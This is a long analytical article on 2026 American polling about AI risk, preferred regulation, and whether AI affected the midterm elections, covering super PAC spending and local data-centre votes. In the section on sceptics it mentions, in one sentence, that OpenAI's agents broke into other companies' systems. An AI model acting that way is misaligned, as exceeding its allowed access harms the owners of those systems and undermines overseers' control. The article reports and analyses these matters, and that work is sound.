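Voters who worry about AI getting out of control may be thinking of people misusing it rather than AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In the ABC poll, the most common fear was that AI would hack secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. Hacking could fall under either concern, since a criminal can order it or an agent can do it without being told.

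The ABC poll also found that 62% saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. The figure matches the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll by coincidence, but the subjects are related. People would lose control slowly as they got used to asking AI, without being overpowered. Majorities of all three party groups called this a high risk, from 55% of Republicans to 68% of Democrats, and it worried people under 50 more than older people.

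The party figures from the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September suggest that about 42% of respondents called the risks of AI "very serious", assuming the three party groups were the same size. That is between the share who see a high risk of extinction and the share who are worried. But respondents could have been thinking of jobs, hacking, extinction or all three, so the figure doesn't measure any one fear. According to the headline on YouGov's article, many Americans also expect big benefits from AI. Views were similarly mixed in the ABC poll, where 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

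Far more people want AI kept under control than think it will kill everyone. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in the AP-NORC poll from late September, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce, even though people find job losses much easier to believe in than extinction. That makes sense, because people can want protection against something they don't expect to happen.

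### A fear that has grown on the left

In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, well before the incidents of 2026, 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. October's figure was almost the same, at 62%, but the two polls asked different questions of different populations, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion stayed the same.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has a better comparison over time. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

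Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. Conservatives' concern didn't fall, as it should have if they had simply adopted his view. His dismissal may still have kept them from becoming more worried when liberals did. Liberals may also have changed for a reason of their own, such as growing distrust of the technology companies whose leaders had reconciled with Trump.

### What specialists estimate

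On 8 September, three weeks before the October poll, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that people in the AI industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives use milder words with the press. One of his posts had 24 million views within two days.

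Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that he gave the speed of progress as his reason. Because he considers the risk from current models low, most of the danger in his estimate must come later, from systems that don't exist yet, rather than being spread evenly at about 1% a year.

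The 10% may also depend on a condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported it as the chance "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger meant only a future in which developers fail to build good safeguards, his overall estimate is lower. For example, an even chance of building safeguards that worked perfectly would reduce it to 5%. If he had already allowed for the chance that developers succeed, the 10% is the overall risk. Voters who saw only a headline such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) would not have learned about the condition or the ten-year period.

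Hubinger is not unusual among specialists. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Such a loss of control is a broader outcome than extinction, because people could survive it.

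*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of a much larger group, in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The survey is better evidence of what the field thinks than a few posts by people at one company. But it does not show that half the field agrees with Hubinger, because its question combined extinction with disempowerment and the wording that Alexander quotes has no ten-year limit. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer.

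Alexander cites the survey to counter the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or to get rules that suit them. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, and he says several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good reason to think the warnings are sincere, though sincere people can still be wrong about the future.

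### What the sceptics answer

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and often called a "godfather" of AI, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The article was published apparently while Ipsos was interviewing voters. LeCun has argued for years that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, and that an intelligent machine will not want to dominate people unless someone gives it that desire.

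If he is right about language models, AI that could overpower humanity is probably much further away than Hubinger thinks. His argument about motives is less reassuring, because an agent that pursues an ordinary task by harmful means can do damage without wanting power, and the damage could grow with its abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, which can be explained without assuming that they wanted power.

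Other critics object to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate, though nobody has ever observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, cites another technologist, Bryan Cantrill, who thinks spreading fear in this way is irresponsible.

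Gold is right that Hubinger's figure is unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, which rests on records of millions of houses. Hubinger has no such records, and an equally well-informed colleague could say 1% or 50% without making an obvious mistake. But the lack of records undermines LeCun's "zero" at least as much as Hubinger's "more than 10%", because being certain that something won't happen takes more evidence than thinking it might.

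The same uncertainty affects the opinion polls. The third of adults who called extinction a high risk had no record to consult either, and specialists disagreed widely.

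## What regulation voters want and what they would give up for it

In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. "Stricter regulation" is easy to support because it doesn't specify the rule, what voters would give up for it or who would enforce it. Voters who want a ban on superintelligence, labels on fake videos or protection for office jobs would all give the same answer.

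Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from early October, with 66% of Americans wanting more regulation and 12% wanting less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more. A member of Congress can conclude from these numbers that a bill would be welcome, but can learn almost nothing from them about what it should contain.

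### Polls that asked for more detail

Six pollsters asked about a cost, about the government's efforts so far, or about who should take charge.

- Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe the 2025 survey.
- Fox News uses a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, and they draw names at random from a national voter file. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, cover two of its polls.
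- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has both sets of answers.
- CNN commissioned a September poll from the research firm SSRS. Song (2026), in *Are You Worried Too?*, and The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* give the same party figures for it.
- Reuters/Ipsos asked about safety and a slowdown in the September poll that Lange reported.
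- Quinnipiac University asked about independent safety standards a week later. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the results.

The party columns in the table show the share who gave the first answer listed. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
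|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults, number not found | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, speed 9% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully, about 80%; rapidly, about 20% | – | – | – |
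| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, right amount 26%, too much 8% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The same | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% | 57% | 45% | 47% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | Public interest 80%, innovation 19% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
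| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Too little, too much or about the right amount? | Too little 68%, right amount 22%, too much 8% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| CNN/SSRS, September 2026 | 1,206 adults | Has the federal government done enough to regulate AI? | Not enough 71% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or for the US to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% | – | – | – |
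| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% | – | – | – |

The share of Annenberg Public Policy Center respondents who answered "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. The figure for independents is also uncertain. In May, Annenberg reported that 72% of the 115 independents in the first wave said "too little". By August it had reclassified some respondents and counted 162 independents in the same wave, 61% of whom gave that answer.

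The share who say the government has done too little also depends on how many people give no opinion. In an early June poll of registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, 45% said there was too little regulation, 23% said the amount was about right and 13% said there was too much. The other 19% gave no answer, compared with 1% in Annenberg's surveys. Among people who did answer, "too little" rises to 56% in The Center Square's poll and 69% in Annenberg's summer wave. Undecided voters therefore explain a little under half of the difference between the two polls, and the rest may come from the samples or the wording.

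### Slower development and the race with China

Most people say they would accept slower progress. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. The other 32% were unsure or didn't answer. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is close to the 81% who favoured a slowdown among people with an opinion in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

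Far fewer people support a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about another September poll, also reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Gallup's 80% is weaker evidence of support for new rules than it seems. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which is usually easier to support than creating them, even though the United States had no general AI safety law to maintain. It also combined AI safety with data security, so a person who cared only about the privacy of their medical records had a good reason to choose the rules. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the survey did not explore which rules people wanted.

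Many of the same people want the United States to win the AI race. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said staying ahead of China was important, so at least half of adults held both views. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59% wanted both that lead and rules on AI. Claims Journal notes that Quinnipiac's results do not show whether people would put safety or staying ahead of China first.

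Reuters/Ipsos did make people choose between safety and not falling behind, and about three times as many chose safety. But few people want to oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", and the question did not describe what falling behind would involve. A voter who believes the United States can be careful and still lead gives up nothing by choosing safety. Trump argues that it can't do both. A pollster could test this trade-off directly by asking whether people would still support a safety law if it caused China to overtake the United States.

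Two Fox News polls suggest that which voters favor caution on AI depends on what they would have to give up. In December, when the alternative to caution was keeping ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 were more cautious than voters aged 65 and over. In May, when the alternative was promoting innovation, the older group was more cautious, with 88% putting the public interest first, compared with 66% of voters under 30. Older voters may worry more about China, and younger ones may value new technology more, but each age group in a poll of about 1,000 voters is small.

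An agreement with other countries would reduce the risk of losing the lead, but voters are almost evenly divided on whether to seek one. In the May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and the same share of Republicans preferred independence.

### Support for particular rules

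The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger AI rules, published a more detailed survey in June. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people join by choice, a weaker kind of sample than Gallup's or Annenberg's. The institute made respondents choose between pairs of policies:

| First policy | Second policy | Chose the first | Chose the second |
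|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | A ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

The first result is the least useful because the institute described the standards as protection against bioweapons and loss of control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The choice between required and voluntary review is much closer to the real dispute in Washington, and voters still chose required review by almost three to one. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

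Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently did so because it was the only protection offered. This result is unfavorable to Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, but his bill would also create a new agency, and the institute did not test that combination.

The same thing happened with data centres. In the institute's survey, 57% preferred no data centre to a local one with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the local one came with safety requirements and help for workers. Some of the 56% who wanted limits on data centres in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll may therefore have been objecting to unregulated AI as well as to the buildings. However, the institute's survey did not include the option of a centre with lower electricity bills or less noise, which might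 have mattered more to people living nearby.

In the same survey, 86% said the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", in line with the support for human control that Labow reported. The question did not say how the switch would work. It could mean cutting off access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from its users or shutting down the power to a data centre. Shutting down the power might also leave a hospital or a bank without a model it depended on, and some of the 86% might then want an exception.

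Support is also high for rules that would give the government real power. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Eighty percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system, a kind of power that Bannon and Amodei both want.

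The University of Maryland did the most to test whether such support holds up after people hear arguments against it. Its Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Before giving their own view, respondents read a briefing and then the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed.

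Between 59% and 69% of respondents found arguments against regulation convincing, such as the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing, so at least a third must have found both sides convincing. In the end, 79% still supported a government test before companies could use certain AI programs, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 78% supported audits of programs already in use.

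The survey was about AI that makes important decisions on matters such as hiring, loans and health care. A voter can want the government to test a hiring program for bias without having any opinion on frontier models. The sample also came from opt-in panels, though the programme weighted it by party and other characteristics.

### Who should write and enforce the rules

Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In a December Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

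The split may partly reflect the list of answers, because it apparently did not include independent experts. They were the most popular choice when Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI:

| Body | Chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
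| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Gallup found an even clearer preference for outside testers. In its survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own. People could choose more than one. Gallup also found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

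Experts can test a model, but they need legal authority to fine its developer or take it off the market, so the government would still have to be involved. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. Yet in May, 77% told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. If both figures applied to the same voters, at least 40% would have wanted urgent action from a government they did not trust to regulate AI properly.

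Those two answers can be compatible. Someone who thinks food inspectors are incompetent may still want food inspection, and would probably ask for better inspectors. But the distrust could cause trouble for a law after it passed, because many people would already be inclined to blame a federal agency that delayed a popular product or missed a dangerous one.

The answers about the industry are harder to reconcile. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 43% said industry-drafted regulations were mainly for the companies' benefit, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet the tech industry narrowly came first in Fox News' December poll, and in May, 54% of voters said it should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government. Some may have meant that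 companies should have the power to decide, while others probably meant that companies should have to fix the problems they cause.

Whether people prefer federal or state regulation also depends on how the question is asked. In Annenberg's first survey, more than three times as many people chose federal leadership as state leadership, but a third were unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress passed a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules with no such limit, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating it.

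The institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is true for now, because Congress has not passed a law. But one could also add the first and last groups and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law existed. The administration wants federal law to override the states, so it could cite the same survey in its favour if it supported a real federal law. The question did not say how strong that law would have to be, which is the main dispute in Congress.

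### Whether the polls give a mandate for a law

Supporters of a federal AI law can argue that voters have already given Congress a mandate to act, and they have better evidence for this than the October question about stricter regulation. Majorities in both parties favoured government testing after reading the case against it. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Fox News, CNN and Quinnipiac, which have no obvious common interest in the result, all found large majorities for more caution or more government action.

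When the University of Maryland first asked about government tests in March 2024, while Biden was president, 81% were in favour, and 79% were in favour a year and a half later under Trump. This support therefore did not begin with dislike of Trump or the incidents of summer 2026.

Opponents can answer that people agree with almost any safety measure when a pollster suggests one. Support for a ban fell by 42 points when a better alternative appeared, so voters' first answers may be a poor guide to what they would accept in a real negotiation. Voters also haven't settled on who should enforce the rules, which a law has to specify. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's account of its first survey that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do", which suggests that voters are more open-minded than set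 on a particular policy.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims a mandate for a particular bill. None of these polls asked people to choose between the Sanders-Casar bill and the law Amodei proposes. Only a third of respondents in Navigator Research's survey included a new federal agency among their choices, and a ban polled badly against mandatory standards.

This argument is weaker against a narrower law that required independent testing of the most powerful models before release and made the companies publish the results. Support for those measures was very high, and more respondents chose binding rules than voluntary ones when asked to pick between them. The AI companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors, so such a law would mostly make that commitment binding and the findings public. Congress could reasonably say that most voters want this, but not yet that they would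 still want it once they knew what they would have to give up for it.

The AI Policy Institute compared required and voluntary review in June, more than three months before Trump and the companies signed the accord, which may also have changed some minds. Some people who wanted required review then might now want to give the voluntary commitments a chance, while others might see the commitments as proof that the companies can afford to comply with required review.

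### The costs that pollsters left out

The polls mention slower development, less innovation and the risk of losing the lead to other countries. These are costs to developers or to the country as a whole, and a respondent may not expect to notice them. None of the polls asked people whether they would:

- pay more for an AI subscription or for products made with AI
- wait six months or a year longer for a useful new tool
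- pay higher taxes to fund a regulator with enough skilled staff
- accept slower economic growth or a fall in their retirement savings
- lose access to a model they already used if the government found it unsafe.

Voters would probably find delayed medical progress the hardest of these sacrifices to accept. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, 50% picked its effect on health and science. Of the 13 areas of life Annenberg asked about across its two surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one (57% to 16%). A parent of a sick child might support safety testing in general but object if it delayed a new treatment.

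The closest evidence on what people would give up for regulation comes from frequent AI users, who have the most to lose from delays. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation. Regular users are therefore only slightly less keen on regulation, but the questions they answered also did not mention any trade-off.

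A pollster could measure what voters would give up by describing one law, such as required outside testing of new models, and randomly assigning each respondent a delay of zero, one month, six months, one year or two years. With 4,500 adults, each delay would have about 900 respondents, enough to detect a difference in support of about five points between any two. A second version could use a monthly charge instead of a delay. If support stayed above half at a one-year delay or at $10 a month, the case for a mandate would be much stronger. If support fell sharply for delays longer than a month, members of Congress would have good reason to be wary of relying on the 86% who said yes to standards "even if it slows down AI development".

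## Whether the issue changes votes

Members of Congress also have to judge whether voters would punish them for doing nothing about AI. That depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take.

Suppose a voter wants strict rules for AI but worries most about the price of food and fuel. The Republican in her district supports AI rules and the Democrat opposes them. She thinks the Democrat would do more about prices, so she votes for the Democrat. A pollster would correctly count her as someone who wants strict rules, but her opinion on AI did not affect her vote.

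The candidates also have to differ on AI. If both support the same rules, or neither mentions them, even a voter who cares only about AI has to choose on other grounds.

### What voters call the biggest problem

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, commented on the October poll for Reuters. According to 商傳媒's summary, he said AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, the issue most Americans cared about most. Polls can measure whether it is their top issue.

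The usual method is to ask people to name the country's biggest problem. In July, Gallup (2026) let 1,200 adults answer in their own words. The polling firm Echelon Insights gives voters a list. AI was not on the list in its *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), but it was in two later rounds published by the news site Puck, the *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and the *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

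| Poll | How people answered | Most common answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, October 2025 | List of 15 issues | Cost of living, 24% | Not listed ("something else", 4%) |
| Puck, April 2026 | The same list plus AI | Cost of living, 27% | 1% |
| Puck, July 2026 | The same list plus AI | Cost of living, 29% | 2% |
| Gallup, 1–19 July 2026 | Own words | Government and poor leadership, 28% | Less than 0.5% |
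| Reuters/Ipsos, 21–24 August 2026 | List of 14 problems | Economy, unemployment and jobs, 22% | Not listed ("other", 7%) |

Counting second choices hardly raises AI's share. When Puck included them in July, AI reached 4% and the cost of living 45%. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), also from July, voters most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about the economy, and many specifically mentioned prices.

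Senior congressional staff had the same impression. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly identical answers on both issues.

An issue can change votes even if few voters rank it highly. In July, only 2% of voters named abortion as their first or second choice, fewer than named AI, yet some Americans will never vote for a candidate who disagrees with them about abortion. Those voters know whom to support because the two parties have taken opposite sides on abortion for decades, while people voting on AI would have to study each candidate's position.

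A small group can also decide a close race. Suppose 2% of voters care most about AI and a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all voters, switch from the Republican to the Democrat because of it. The margin would move by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This would change the result only in the closest contests, and the real effect could be smaller, since many people who worry about AI vote Democratic anyway.

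### How an answer list can hide an issue

The August Reuters/Ipsos poll did not list AI as an answer, so people whose main concern was AI had to choose "other" or the nearest listed answer. The 7% who chose "other" included people with any unlisted concern, so few of them can have meant AI. More people may have chosen a listed answer because of AI.

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who said his main concern about AI was lost jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. If he considered this the country's biggest problem, he could have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs" on the Ipsos list. Someone whose electricity bill had risen because of a data centre might have chosen the same answer.

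Echelon Insights added AI to an otherwise unchanged list of issues. Very few people chose it, and the share choosing "something else" barely moved, from 4% in October 2025 to 3% in July 2026, so leaving AI off the older list had hidden little. But the new list also offered "jobs and the economy" and "cost of living", so a voter like Theusch still had to decide whether his problem was AI or work.

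Open questions avoid that difficulty, but someone has to sort the answers into categories afterwards. Gallup's closest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". A person who said "AI taking our jobs" might be counted there or under unemployment, which only 1% mentioned. AI scored close to zero even though respondents could name several problems, and the answers add up to 133%.

The polls' dates are a bigger weakness than their wording, because none of them covers the warnings and calls for a slowdown in September. The importance voters give an issue can change quickly. In Gallup's series, the share naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Concern about AI could have risen similarly in the autumn, though the cost of living was still voters' main concern when the October Reuters/Ipsos poll closed.

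### What candidates offered

*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that neither party was willing to make use of the widespread mistrust of AI companies. Pew Research Center found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in the AP-NORC poll of late September the most common answer was to trust neither party.

Opposition to a technology can't affect many votes under those conditions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a late-October survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter who shared that view could act on it only if the candidates disagreed about it.

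Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become prominent in major races by early October. They were easier to campaign on than AI risks such as recursive self-improvement, which few candidates can explain how they would address. A data centre is built in a specific place, near people who live there, and a candidate can promise to stop it.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in parts of ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposed to data centres won 40 of them, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

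These votes had consequences, so they are better evidence of what people want than poll answers are, but they are weak evidence that people fear AI itself. Capital B, a non-profit news organisation, reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. All three objections would also apply to a data centre used only to store photographs. Someone who fears losing control of AI might still welcome a local data centre's tax revenue, since the company would otherwise build in the next county, and a daily chatbot user might vote against a data centre next door because of the noise.

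The places that voted were probably not typical either. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a project or because local opponents have organised. Nationally, 56% of registered voters supported limits. If support for restrictions had averaged the same in the 41 places, with a standard deviation of five points between places, restrictions would have won in about 36 of them. They won in 40, which suggests that support in these places was somewhat higher than in the country as a whole, or varied less from place to place than assumed here. The count also doesn't show how large the majorities were, since a measure passes whether it gets 51% or 80%.

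Even a landslide on a ballot measure would not show how much the issue matters to voters compared with others, because they decide on that issue alone. Someone can vote to restrict data centres and then choose a candidate for Congress because of prices. Evidence that the issue affected the choice of candidate has to come from the races themselves.

### Money from both sides of the AI debate

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. There were two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans:

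- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The spending became a campaign issue too. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported on an October poll in which voters judged money from the AI industry more harshly than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. AI could therefore also affect votes through campaign money, without appearing in a list of issues. In July, 17% of voters told Puck that political corruption was the country's biggest problem, and some may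 have been thinking of technology companies and their donations.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

By the morning after the election, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Across those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

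However, cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million in White's headline. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Stan's figure. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million opposing him.

Win rates can mislead in the other direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall record would be weak evidence of whether voters liked its position on AI.

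White thinks November showed more clearly than the primaries whether voters were turning against technology money, but the difference in results between the parties makes that doubtful. The three candidates backed by Fairshake who lost competitive general elections were all Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost Congress. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, which found that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. A general swing against the party explains their defeats more easily.

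The money may still have affected Congress. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of the groups' record, and the same could be true of Leading the Future. Members who saw it lose its largest competitive race have less reason to fear it, even if no one there voted on the basis of AI.

### South Carolina and New York

That race was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump won by about 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

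This is the best case for the view that AI changed votes. A Democratic victory in such a Republican state needs more explanation than an ordinary bad year for Republicans, and Andrews evidently thought the nickname would help her. But candidates use many lines of attack, and a win doesn't show that any particular one worked. The nickname was also about data centres, so it could have appealed to people who were angry about electricity bills and had no view on AI safety.

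A comparison within the state would be more informative, because voters chose a governor on the same ballot and both Republican candidates faced the same national mood. If Graham did much worse than her party's candidate for governor, especially in counties with proposed data centres, the issue probably hurt her. If the gap was similar in every county, differences between the two candidates would be a more likely cause.

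Party loyalty doesn't decide primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending was more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the election cycle.

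Bores finished second, but his defeat does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but another supporter of AI safety won. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and still lost, so the race is poor evidence that either side's spending is effective.

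### Whether AI helped Democrats win Congress

The strongest claim about the result comes from Chow (2026), who writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro argue in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in the left-wing magazine In These Times, that the industry's spending hurt its own side.

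The claim that AI helped is plausible, since "helped" could mean a few thousand votes in a few districts. Showing that AI was necessary is much harder. Chow's article appeared the morning after the election, before anyone could have compared results near data centres with results elsewhere. In the August Ipsos poll, before the September warnings, registered voters already preferred Democrats for Congress by 41% to 35%. Trump was unpopular and prices were high, so Democrats had enough reasons to expect a good election without AI.

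AI money backfired only if a candidate would have done better without it, which is a stronger claim than that it failed to prevent her loss. A poll showing that voters dislike AI money doesn't settle whether it backfired, because many voters never learn who paid for an advertisement. A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, some with the industry's support and some without. Even that would be difficult, because super PACs choose whom to support, and a candidate who gets $4.8 million in a state her party normally wins may already be in trouble.
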